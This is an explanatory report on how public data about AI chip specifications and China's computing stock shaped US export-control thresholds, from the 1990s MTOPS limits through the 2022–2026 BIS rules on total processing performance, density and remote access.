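# Public data on AI chips and China's computing power in the design of US export controls

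## What do the US chip controls restrict, and which numbers do they depend on?

US export controls require sellers to get the government's permission before shipping the fastest AI chips to China and a number of other countries. The Commerce Department issued the first general set of rules on 7 October 2022 and has rewritten it several times since. Whether a sale is restricted depends mostly on numbers, such as how many calculations a chip performs per second, how much silicon it uses to do so, and how much computing a foreign data centre rents to Chinese customers. Manufacturers publish some of these numbers in data sheets. Nobody publishes an official count of the chips already in China, so researchers outside government estimate it from company accounts, customs records, court papers and news reports.

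### What an AI chip does, and how to measure it

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed to multiply and add very large tables of numbers, many at a time. Training a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well, and running it afterwards both consist mostly of this arithmetic. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on this hardware, gives Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium as leading examples. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all of them, mainly in Taiwan. They also need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor and feeds it data, and three firms make most of that memory. Because there are so few suppliers, a government that can control them can control most of the world's supply of AI chips.

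Chip makers state speed in operations per second, where one operation is a single multiplication or addition. Engineers write FLOP for one such operation (the letters stand for "floating-point operation") and FLOP/s for the rate. The two abbreviations are easy to confuse. FLOP/s describes how fast a chip works, while FLOP describes the size of a job, such as the total arithmetic that goes into training a model, which is its training compute. A simple product connects them:

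training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of that peak reached in practice × seconds of running

Developers link thousands of chips because one chip would take too long to train a large model. Suppose, for illustration, that training takes 10²⁵ operations and a chip performs 10¹⁵ per second at its peak. One chip running at peak speed would need more than 300 years. Ten thousand chips would need about twelve days at peak speed, or about a month at 40% of it. The chips have to share intermediate results throughout training, so the rate at which they exchange data (interconnect bandwidth) matters too. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by Grunewald and Phenicie, cites an Epoch AI analysis in which the use of more chips accounts for the largest part of the growth in training compute, ahead of longer runs and faster chips.

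Chip controls are harder to write because a buyer who cannot get fast chips can, up to a point, buy more slow ones instead. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, suggested in its guide to the October 2023 rule that US officials may have worried about this substitution.

A chip's speed is also hard to interpret without its bit length, the number of binary digits the chip uses to represent each number. Halving the bit length makes numbers less precise but roughly doubles the speed, so a seller could make the same chip look twice as fast by quoting 8-bit operations instead of 16-bit ones. Since October 2023, the legal measure has been total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the bit length and takes the highest result. A hypothetical chip that performs 500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 1,000 trillion 8-bit ones, scores 8,000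 either way.

To add up different kinds of chips, analysts usually convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. A country's or company's compute stock is the total for all the chips it holds.

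The H100-equivalent is a convenient but crude unit. Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy because it is based on chips' specifications, and their actual performance can fall well short of those. Epoch AI's sales totals also aim to count chips when they are delivered, even if they are not yet running. Memory and the links between chips can matter as much as arithmetic speed for running models, as opposed to training them, and in November 2026 Epoch AI released a separate index for that purpose, which it lists on its page *AI chips*. Two countries with the same number of H100-equivalents may get quite different amounts of work out of them.

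### The bureau, the licence and the interim rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls. It assigns a code to each class of controlled goods on its Commerce Control List. The October 2022 rule added the codes 3A090 for high-performance chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them.

Under a licence requirement, the exporter of a listed item must apply to BIS before shipping. BIS reviews the application under either a "presumption of denial", which means it starts from a refusal, or "case-by-case" review, which has no default answer. The same requirement can therefore work as a near-ban or as a permit system, and the government can switch between the two without changing the list of controlled chips.

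The US also needs the foreign direct product rule to control a chip made in a Taiwanese factory. This rule extends US controls to certain goods that foreign companies make with American technology or software. Thea Kendler, then the assistant secretary for export administration, said in a briefing six days after the rule came out that it would cover foreign-made chips and Chinese chip designs that met the same technical parameters (written text in Kendler (2022), *Public Briefing on Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) rule*).

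Most of the rules covered here are interim final rules, which an agency puts into force before inviting comments and can amend later. In 2022 the chip restrictions took effect on 21 October, while the comment period ran until 12 December. Companies complained, with one commenter asking BIS to return to consulting industry before publishing rules and others asking for longer notice. BIS replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that interim rules were not new, and that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire chip-making equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. BIS had consulted its technical advisory committees before the first rule and, by its own account, worked with them extensively afterwards on new chip parameters.

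Formal public comments on the 2022 thresholds could affect only the 2023 ones, so outsiders could influence the first version only by publishing beforehand or through direct access to an official or a committee. Outsiders also can't see much of the official record. BIS told commenters that the law, with limited exceptions, forbids it to release certain kinds of information about licences unless disclosure serves the national interest.

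BIS does not always write its own rules. Its press release on the November 2026 rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

### What the government said it wanted

In the preamble to its October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) named three uses of advanced computing that it wanted to hinder. The first was military modernisation. The bureau wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, and to improve autonomous systems for tasks such as electronic warfare, radar and jamming. The second was the design and testing of weapons, including nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. The third was surveillance, by which the bureau meant AI tools that monitor and track citizens without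 regard for human rights.

Citing a recent speech by the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, Assistant Secretary Kendler added that the United States would no longer settle for a relative advantage in advanced logic and memory chips and would try to keep as large a lead as possible. This aim is broader than keeping chips from a particular customer, such as a weapons programme, and knowing whether the lead is growing requires measuring both American and Chinese capabilities.

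China's strategy of removing barriers between civilian and military research, which US officials call military-civil fusion, means that a chip that goes to a commercial laboratory may end up serving the army. Checking the buyer therefore does little to prevent military use, so BIS chose to restrict the chips themselves according to their speed. In response to a question asked before the briefing about which definition of AI the bureau had in mind, Kendler said that the controls were based on the chip's technical parameters and not on any definition of AI.

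A rule based on chip speed is fairly easy to apply, since an exporter can check a chip's speed more reliably than a customer's intentions. But the same processor can simulate a warhead or run a shopping assistant, so the aims in the rule's preamble don't determine a limit in operations per second, and regulators have to choose one.

The emphasis later moved towards the models themselves. By October 2023, as CSET noted, BIS was describing its concern as chips that could train frontier AI models with military applications. The 2026 rule on rented chips speaks of computing power at a level that can train or run advanced models. (It calls them "SI" models. An executive order has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in such documents, and the meaning is the same.)

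### The rules from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 BIS began requiring licences to export chips to China if they exceeded both a speed threshold and an interconnect bandwidth threshold. Nvidia then designed chips for the Chinese market that stayed below the interconnect threshold. In October 2023 BIS dropped that threshold, introduced TPP and performance density (TPP divided by the chip's applicable area in square millimetres), and extended the controls to 43 more countries. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory to the controls (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). In January 2025 it published the Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme with national limits on chip purchases and controls on some model weights (the internal numbers of a trained model). Companies had until 15 May to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced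 semiconductors* (2025), but that month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. In April 2025 the Commerce Department restricted the H20, which Nvidia had built to comply with the earlier thresholds, and in July it lifted the restriction, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its faster H200 to China. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and equivalent chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, with conditions. In November 2026 BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) required licences for chips going to data centres anywhere in the world that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

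The November rule also formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, which had remained in the regulations, unenforced, for a year and a half. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a long-term trend towards wider controls, "albeit in fits and starts". That seems fair for the period as a whole, though the H20 and H200 decisions loosened controls.

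### Five quantities and where to look for them

Over these four years the controls expanded from individual chips to their memory, then to countries' total chip purchases, and then to computing power located outside China. Each extension required a different kind of information. People designing controls need to know how fast chips are, how much computing it takes to train a leading model, how many chips China has, how many are smuggled in and how many it can make.

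Chip speed is the best documented of these numbers, because sellers want customers to know it and publish it in data sheets, product pages and press releases. CSET used such public sources to work out the legal status of more than 100 chips after the October 2023 rule. Its only difficulty was with performance density, because it could not find the area of some chips. One test in that rule is whether a company designed or marketed a chip for data centres, so marketing can itself affect a chip's legal status. For H200 sales to China, however, BIS requires an independent American laboratory to check the seller's specifications before export.

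Evidence on training needs comes from developers' technical papers, code repositories and model cards, the short descriptions that accompany a release, but what they disclose is patchy. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* reviewed such documents for the 4,000 models most downloaded from the Hugging Face platform by early May 2026. Zhipu AI was the only notable laboratory it could record as using Huawei's Ascend chips. Press reports had widely linked DeepSeek to the same chips, but its model cards and technical reports did not mention them.

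China's stock of chips is harder to estimate, and no single kind of record covers it. Analysts can divide the revenue in sellers' earnings reports by chip prices to estimate how many chips were sold. They can use customs records, which Epoch AI combines with data on domestic production in its database of chip imports. Or they can list the large computing clusters that companies and governments have made public. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) used a list of clusters and treated its Chinese figures as a lower bound, because coverage was limited and the country's computing infrastructure is opaque. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a cluster's location does not determine who uses it, since many are open to customers over a network, so a count of chips inside China leaves out the ones that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia.

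The main sources on smuggled chips are criminal indictments and investigative journalism. Some of this evidence concerns diversion, the redirection of a legally sold chip to a forbidden buyer or country. The rest concerns the market within China, where reporters have counted vendors and asked about the size of orders. They can do this because reselling a controlled chip is not illegal there, as Epoch AI notes. An indictment is only an allegation, however, and chips that left the legal supply chain may never have reached China. The larger gap in the evidence is undetected smuggling, which analysts can estimate only by assuming a detection rate. Officials also have to judge the risk of smuggling for each country. The November 2026 rule added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil on the ground that the risk of diversion there was too high.

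Official data is scarcest for Chinese production. Epoch AI tracks sales by the Chinese designers Huawei and Cambricon alongside those of American firms, but companies do not disclose exact sales for most chips. Analysts' estimates and media reports fill part of the gap. Imports of memory and manufacturing equipment also help in estimating production, since a factory cannot finish more AI chips than it has memory for. The amount China produces matters for licensing because Kendler said in 2022 that BIS would consider foreign availability when it reviewed applications. If Chinese factories could supply an equivalent chip in quantity, refusing a licence would make an American company lose the sale while denying China little.

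## What public analysis existed before the first rule in October 2022?

US officials limited computer exports by speed long before anyone sold an AI chip, and in the 1990s they began asking outside researchers where to set the limit. That research was an early attempt to derive a legal threshold partly from open data, and government auditors later examined its evidence in some detail. Public analysis of AI chips themselves began only in about 2018.

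### A speed limit for supercomputers

In 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to control supercomputer exports jointly. At first they used a list of about ten machines, under unpublished terms. In 1991 they replaced the list with a performance measure in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The formula, called composite theoretical performance, combined the peak rates of a machine's processors and adjusted them for word length, which later chip rules call bit length. A 64-bit operation counted as one operation and a 32-bit operation as two thirds of one. The formula covered only the hardware, not the software or how well the machine did real work.

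The first limit, 195 MTOPS, was outdated by 1993. When President Clinton visited the workstation maker Silicon Graphics that year, an employee asked for the limits to be removed because the company's workstations now exceeded them. The administration raised the limit to 1,500 MTOPS in early 1994 and was reviewing it again a year later. The Commerce and Defense departments sponsored a Stanford study to help with that review.

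In *Building on the Basics* (1995), Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart wanted a method that others could check and repeat. They argued that a limit made sense only if some problem important to national security required a fast computer, some country of concern was capable of working on that problem, and governments could stop computers of that speed from spreading. If all three conditions held, there would be a range of workable limits.

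The bottom of the range was the speed of the fastest computer that governments could no longer control, either because it sold too widely or because a country of concern already had its equal. Any limit below that would burden exporters without stopping anyone. The top was the speed required by the least demanding military application that still needed a faster computer. A limit above that would leave computers fast enough for that application uncontrolled.

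The researchers based the lower bound on a machine's power and size, how easily a buyer could add processors, how many units had been sold, and through which channels. They assumed that a model could no longer be controlled about two years after its launch. For the upper bound, they asked people who ran defence applications for the smallest computer that would do the job, then looked up its MTOPS rating.

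The lower bound was 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. The upper bound was about 7,000 MTOPS, the level at which applications such as radar image processing began. Another group of applications, including military weather forecasting, began at about 10,000. Some well-known applications needed less computing power than the lower bound. Engineers could design the F-22 fighter without a supercomputer, and it was already impossible to control exports of computers good enough to design a working nuclear weapon.

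The rising lower bound was also about to close the range. The study projected that this bound would reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade, so it urged officials to redo the calculation at least once a year. The study was limited to about three months, and it described hard data on what the applications needed as inadequate and often nonexistent.

### What the auditors made of it

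*Building on the Basics* is one of the best-documented cases of outside research shaping an export threshold. In January 1996 the government allowed exporters to sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in China and Russia without a licence. Sales to military or weapons-related users there needed a licence from 2,000 MTOPS. According to Georgia Tech's catalogue entry, the study became much of the basis for these changes. Georgia Tech later employed Goodman, so it is not a neutral source. But *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office, GAO), also describes the study as a key element in the decision. The Defense Department objected that the study was one of many sources. GAO reviewed all four sources that officials had named and found that the officials had consistently cited only this one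 in public.

GAO thought much less of the evidence itself. Goodman and colleagues defined "uncontrollable" partly by the cost of control but did not calculate that cost. Their estimates of the number of units at which tracking became difficult ranged from 200 to several thousand. They also did not assess what countries of concern could do with faster computers, although the departments had asked them to. The principal author told GAO that the US government did not systematically collect such data. Officials could not explain how they had arrived at a threshold of 2,000 MTOPS for military users when the study judged all computers below 4,000 MTOPS uncontrollable.

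The auditors also surveyed the market themselves and concluded that countries such as China could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. The Commerce Department called this test of foreign availability a Cold War concept that made little sense in open global markets. The study team also sent comments, and GAO's reply to them appears in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 105-871*.

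GAO was right that the lower bound looked precise but was largely a judgement. The study was more accurate than GAO about the trend, however. Two years later, GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had linked ordinary, uncontrolled computers into clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit for China was 28,000. Government experts and industry representatives told the auditors that MTOPS was no longer a valid basis for licensing. GAO also noted that Goodman and other researchers had admitted in a 1998 follow-up study that neither they nor the government knew enough to say which countries could productively use such computers for particular military purposes.

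### A new formula leaves out short operations

By 2002 the limit stood at 190,000 MTOPS, almost a thousand times the 1991 figure. In 2004 the Commerce Department convened a panel of experts, as GAO had recommended, and in 2006 it replaced MTOPS with a measure called Adjusted Peak Performance:

adjusted peak performance = sum over all processors of (weight × peak 64-bit floating-point operations per second)

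The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and 0.3 for all other processors. The unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), a trillion weighted operations per second. Officials set the new limit at 0.75 WT, which a machine built from non-vector processors would reach at a peak of 2.5 trillion operations per second and a vector machine at about 0.83 trillion.

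The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains why the bureau dropped short operations from the formula. Cheap processors had gained multimedia features that performed many short operations, and counting these overstated a computer's scientific capability by up to a factor of two. The bureau wanted to control the specialised machines that mattered most for national security and stop controlling widely available ones.

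Adjusted Peak Performance counts only operations of 64 bits or more, which made sense for weapons simulation but suits AI poorly. AI training relies heavily on operations of 16 bits or fewer, and an AI chip can be extremely fast at those while its 64-bit speed is modest. This is presumably one reason why the bureau wrote a new measure for AI chips in 2022.

### The Top500 list, and China's departure from it

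The bureau used the Top500, a public ranking of the world's fastest computers, to help choose 0.75 WT. Academics in Tennessee and Mannheim compiled the list from information sent in by the machines' makers and owners, who had to include each machine's result on Linpack, a standard program that solves a large system of equations. Goodman and colleagues had used the list in 1995. They warned that some companies reported more fully than others and that secret installations were missing, but they knew of no better source.

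In the 2006 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the new limit recognised the computing capacity of Chinese clusters then on the Top500. The bureau named a public dataset in its justification for the threshold, so the dataset's influence is explicit.

In *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), GAO also objected that the list was self-reported and that the US government had not verified it. Commerce replied that the organisers checked entries at random, that a vendor caught exaggerating would lose credibility and sales, and that the Defense Department had compared the list with its own test data and found the two consistent. But officials could not show GAO how many machines they had compared, or whether any came from countries of concern. Since 2002 Commerce had attached extensive conditions to its export licences for 29 computers.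 Under the new limit, 28 of them could have gone to countries such as China without a licence.

In 2006, China's presence on the TOP500 list helped to loosen American controls. Over the following decade, that visibility became less comfortable as Chinese supercomputers rose to the top of the list. Tianhe-1A, which China's National University of Defense Technology built for a centre in Tianjin, took first place in November 2010. Its successor Tianhe-2, in Guangzhou, led from 2013 until 2016, when Sunway TaihuLight in Wuxi overtook it.

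In February 2015 the US government put the defence university and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin on the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organisations that cannot receive specified American goods without a licence. The notice in the Federal Register (2015) cites activities contrary to US national security and foreign policy interests. The university had used American processors in supercomputers that officials believed were supporting simulations of nuclear explosions. In 2019 the government added the computer maker Sugon and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology. It described these two and the defence university as the leaders of China's effort to build exascale computers, which perform a billion billion operations per second, and noted that Sugon had publicly acknowledged military customers. A notice in the Federal Register (2021)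 added seven more organisations, including the centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou and the processor designer Phytium.

Any influence of the Top500 ranking on the blacklistings is inferred, unlike in 2006. The US blacklisted the institutions behind China's top-ranked machines, among others, and their names and hardware were public in the Top500. But the government's case depended on military use, which the ranking does not record, and officials had their own intelligence.

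Chinese centres then stopped submitting their fastest computers to the ranking. Specialists reported in 2021 that China was running two exascale systems, one from the Sunway line and one from the Tianhe line, but neither appeared in the ranking. A Chinese team won that year's Gordon Bell Prize, the best-known award in supercomputing, for work on the new Sunway machine. Jack Dongarra, one of the ranking's founders, has linked the missing submissions to US sanctions. The timing fits, but this is an outsider's interpretation, not an official Chinese explanation. If he is right, the sanctions deprived analysts of one of their best sources on Chinese computing.

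### AI chips become a subject of their own

The analysis that treated computing power as the key input to AI came from a different community. In *AI and Compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated how many operations had gone into training well-known models since 2012. They found that the number used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, growing 300,000-fold. The article was not about export controls, but if the trend continued, a developer without access to large numbers of fast chips would soon be unable to keep up.

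Saif Khan, an analyst at CSET, and Alexander Mann argued in *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* (2020) that specialised chips were tens to thousands of times more efficient than general-purpose processors at AI work. A thousandfold advantage, they wrote, equalled 26 years of ordinary progress in general-purpose processors. Khan's main recommendation in this period was to restrict the equipment for making advanced chips, so that China would keep depending on imported chips. Controls on the chips themselves could then target particular users and uses.

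CSET's analysts used public documents to study whether controls on users could work. People's Liberation Army (PLA) units and state-owned defence companies publish many of their purchase records. The Record's *China's PLA has made extraordinary progress in procuring AI for combat* gives the period of CSET's sample as 30 March to 1 December 2020. In a first study of these records, CSET examined 343 contracts for AI-related equipment. Ryan Fedasiuk, Karson Elmgren and Ellen Lu then searched the same collection for AI chips.

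Their report, CSET's *Silicon Twist*, came out in June 2022, four months before the rule. Zafar reports in *AMD, NVIDIA & Intel's Advanced Chips Easily Available To Chinese Army* that 21,088 of the 66,321 records they searched concerned equipment. Searching these for processor keywords left 323 contracts, 24 of which explicitly mentioned graphics processors or other chips used for AI. Only 11 named a specific product, usually with a quantity.

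The 24 contracts covered 97 individual chips, nearly all designed by the American companies Nvidia, Xilinx (now part of AMD), Intel or Microsemi. The analysts found no public record of a military order for a high-end AI chip designed by Huawei's HiSilicon or another leading Chinese company. None of the seven suppliers they identified was on a US list of restricted users. Probably none of the 97 chips would have needed an export licence.

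Ninety-seven chips is very few compared with the thousands that developers link together to train a large model, and some were field-programmable gate arrays, reconfigurable chips with many uses outside AI. The sample also leaves out classified contracts. Zafar reports that the PLA awarded close to 2,000 of them over the same months, and that the open records cannot prove that suppliers delivered what they had agreed to. Four years later, Costello (2026) examined more than 3,800 such records in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*. Those records do not show whether the chips arrived either, as The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* points out. Still, the few dozen contracts in the 2022 study are enough to establish how easily a military buyer could go through an ordinary dealer whom no blacklist covered.

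The analysts concluded from this that chasing intermediaries would be a game of "whack-a-mole". CSET recommended controls based on a chip's physical and technical characteristics instead of its buyer. It added that such controls would need allies' support and warned that an embargo on chip exports to China would alienate partners and endanger the American chip industry.

### From think tank to government

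In October 2022 the government restricted chips by their technical characteristics, much as *Silicon Twist* had proposed. By then, several people from CSET had moved into government. Jason Matheny, the centre's founding director, held senior technology posts at the White House from 2021 until mid-2022. Tarun Chhabra, a senior fellow at the centre, became the National Security Council's senior director for technology in 2021. Khan also joined the council's staff and later advised the commerce secretary. Fedasiuk went on to the State Department. Amodei and Hernandez, who wrote *AI and Compute*, went to the AI company Anthropic, Amodei as a co-founder and Hernandez as an employee.

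Their careers show that people who knew this research well were working close to the decision. The idea of controlling AI through chips may plausibly have reached the government through them, but this isn't evidence that any particular paper led to a clause in the rule. The Commerce Department had been writing speed limits into export rules since before most of these analysts began their careers, and it had its own engineers and technical advisory committees. The rule also differed from what the analysts had published. The United States acted without first securing the allied agreement that *Silicon Twist* called for, and it restricted chips for buyers across China, whereas Khan had emphasized manufacturing equipment. CSET's summary of *Silicon Twist* doesn't propose a number for the limit. GAO was able to question officials about the 1996 thresholds and examine the sources they named, but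 nobody has published a comparable account of how the 2022 rule was written.

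## How did published chip specifications become legal thresholds?

A letter to Nvidia six weeks before the speed limit of October 2022 shows which chip officials had in mind, though no official account explains why they set the limit at that level. Nvidia disclosed the letter in a securities filing, excerpted in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*. On 26 August 2022 the government told the company that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export its A100 chip or the forthcoming H100 to China or Russia. The requirement also applied to any future Nvidia chip whose peak performance and chip-to-chip data rate were both at least "roughly equivalent to the A100". AMD, a smaller rival, also received notice of the new rules, according to SiliconANGLE (2022).

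Nvidia had published the A100's specifications, so officials could turn "roughly equivalent" into numbers by reading a data sheet. The limits in the October rule fit the A100 so closely that they very probably did so.

### A limit drawn around the A100

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China if it met both of these conditions:

bit length × trillions of operations per second ≥ 4,800

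interconnect bandwidth ≥ 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s)

Nvidia's data sheet lists the A100 at 624 trillion 8-bit or 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying either figure by its bit length gives 4,992, which is 4% above the speed limit. In its technical notes, the Bureau of Industry and Security illustrated that limit with a chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit or 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which are the A100's figures rounded down. The bandwidth figure adds up traffic in both directions over all of a chip's connections, except those to memory. The A100's NVLink connections, which join it to other Nvidia chips, carry exactly 600 GB/s.

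The 624 trillion is itself the result of a calculation. A specification table in *NVIDIA Hopper GPU Architecture and H100 Accelerator Announced*, an article from the hardware site AnandTech, gives the A100 432 tensor cores (the units that multiply matrices) and a top clock speed of 1.41 billion cycles per second. In each cycle, each core can multiply 512 pairs of 8-bit numbers and add the products to running totals. The industry counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations:

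432 cores × 512 × 2 × 1.41 billion cycles per second ≈ 624 trillion operations per second

This convention assumes that every core is busy in every cycle, which real software doesn't achieve. BIS adopted it anyway and told exporters to use the highest speed that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. The one exception is sparsity, a shortcut that skips some multiplications by zero. Nvidia advertises the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity, but the rule counts only the 1,979 trillion that the chip can perform without it. Using the advertised figure in the formula therefore gives twice the correct result.

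Basing a legal limit on the specifications in sales brochures has some logic, because a company that understated a chip's speed to avoid needing a licence would also make the chip less attractive to customers.

### How the A800 and H800 avoided the limit

The controls applied only to chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could choose which specification to reduce. Lowering the A100's clock speed by about 4% would have been enough, on paper, to bring it under the processing speed limit. The H100 was at more than three times that limit and would have needed a cut of about 70%. Reducing the interconnect bandwidth worked for both chips.

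Nvidia therefore made the A800 and H800, which had the 8-bit and 16-bit speeds of the A100 and H100 but only 400 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth. The reduction had to be permanent, since the rule also covered chips that were "programmable" to reach 600 GB/s. Each chip's connection to its host computer adds 64 GB/s for the A800 and 128 GB/s for the H800, but the totals stay below 600 GB/s.

The table applies the 2022 and 2023 tests to seven Nvidia chips, using the speeds without sparsity and the bandwidths from Nvidia's published specifications. Density is total processing performance (TPP) per square millimetre of the die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. The interconnect column shows NVLink bandwidth, except for the RTX 4090, which has only its connection to the host computer.

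| Chip | Peak operations (trillions per second × bits) | TPP | Interconnect (GB/s) | Die area (mm²) | Density | For China, October 2022 rule | For China, October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 × 16 | 2,000 | 300 | 815 | 2.5 | No licence | No licence |
| A100 | 624 × 8 | 4,992 | 600 | 826 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 624 × 8 | 4,992 | 400 | 826 | 6.0 | No licence | Licence |
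| H100 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 900 | 814 | 19.4 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 400 | 814 | 19.4 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 296 × 8 | 2,368 | 900 | 814 | 2.9 | No licence | No licence |
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 661 × 8 | 5,285 | 64 | 609 | 8.7 | No licence | Notification |

The rule covered only chips that met both the speed and link thresholds. As the H800 row shows, a chip with 3.3 times the threshold speed was legal to sell because its links were slow. Slow links hurt training because chips spend more time waiting for one another's results, but engineers can arrange the work so that less data moves between chips. DeepSeek, for example, trained on H800s. A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) concluded that chips outside the controls could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those inside.

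### Speed and density in the October 2023 rule

The October 2023 rule abolished the interconnect test. It also tidied up the definition of speed, which had confused exporters:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length of the numbers multiplied

The 2022 notes had defined bit length as the length of the longest input or output. AI chips often multiply 8-bit numbers and keep the running total in 32 bits. Read literally, the notes could have given such a chip four times the score that BIS's own example implied. The new definition counts only the inputs to the multiplication, and the A100 still scores 4,992 under it.

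BIS kept 4,800 as the main limit and added a lower one for chips with a high performance density, meaning high speed relative to their area. That area covers all the chip's logic dies made with non-planar transistors, which manufacturers typically use at 16 nanometres and below. According to CSET, Assistant Secretary Kendler clarified in November 2023 that the area includes the fast memory built into the processor but excludes the separate stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it. If those stacks counted, a designer could lower a chip's density by adding more memory.

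For chips designed or marketed for data centres, the two measures lead to these requirements for sales to China:

| TPP | Density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Notification |
| 1,600 to below 4,800 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Notification |
| Anything else | | None |

Notification means the seller tells BIS before shipping, and BIS has 25 days to decide whether the sale may go ahead or needs a full licence. BIS expected about 3,000 notifications a year but only about 200 additional licence applications. The band therefore let officials see the market just below the limit, including chips they might later want to restrict.

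BIS set a density threshold because buyers might combine many small chips. If a designer split an A100 into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, so a limit on TPP alone would not cover them. But each would also have a third of the area, so its density would still be 6.0 and it would need a licence. Mounting several smaller chips on one circuit board does not avoid the controls either, because exporters must count all the chips on the board together, as CSET explains.

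The rule does not restrict chips with a TPP below 1,600, however dense they are. An H100 cut into ten parts would yield chips with a TPP of 1,583 each, and none would be restricted if they sat on separate boards. The buyer would then need ten boards, with ten sets of connections, to match one H100. That is expensive, and the rule relies only on this expense to deter buyers from using chips below the threshold.

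A simpler remedy would have been to lower the limit on total processing performance (TPP) to 1,600 for all chips. CSET suggests that officials rejected this because it would have caught gaming chips and discontinued data-centre chips, which they did not want to control. For example, Nvidia's V100, launched in 2017, has a TPP of 2,000, but its performance density of 2.5 keeps it outside the rule.

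BIS did not say how it arrived at the density threshold of 5.92. A chip with a TPP of exactly 4,800 would have that density if its area were 811 mm², which is close to the size of both the A100 and the H100. The density threshold may therefore be the TPP threshold divided by the approximate area of those chips, though this is an inference from the arithmetic.

Nvidia's RTX 4090 has a TPP of 5,285 and a density of 8.7, both higher than the A100's. It would need a full licence as a data-centre product, but under the data-centre test it needs only notification because it is sold for gaming. Gaming chips with a TPP below 4,800 need neither.

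### What BIS said it relied on

BIS gave two slightly different accounts of its evidence for these changes. Its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, attributes the removal of the interconnect test to public comments, recent technological developments and an analysis of how the earlier rule had affected national security. In the rule's preamble, BIS wrote that it had continued to study the controls and that open-source reporting, public comments and the intelligence community had revealed new concerns.

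Public information therefore had a documented role in the revision, but BIS did not name any report or say which source showed that the uncontrolled chips were nearly as good for training. It was more specific about the evidence for the wider list of countries and the new controls on subsidiaries. It wrote that "credible open source reporting" had identified Chinese companies that used foreign subsidiaries to buy restricted chips and that ran data centres abroad. Nobody outside the government can tell how much of the basis for the chip parameters came from published analysis and how much came from intelligence or Nvidia's product announcements.

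BIS received 43 relevant comments. Several commenters complained that the 2022 speed measure was hard to calculate, and one pointed out that the rule did not define "operations" and that the industry had no consistent definition either. BIS agreed that the measure was ambiguous. It discussed the problem with its Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, which includes industry experts, and considered publishing a practical manual before deciding to rewrite the control. It then worked closely with the committee on the technical note that defines TPP. Industry's influence on the formula is therefore documented, but any influence it had on where BIS set the limits is not.

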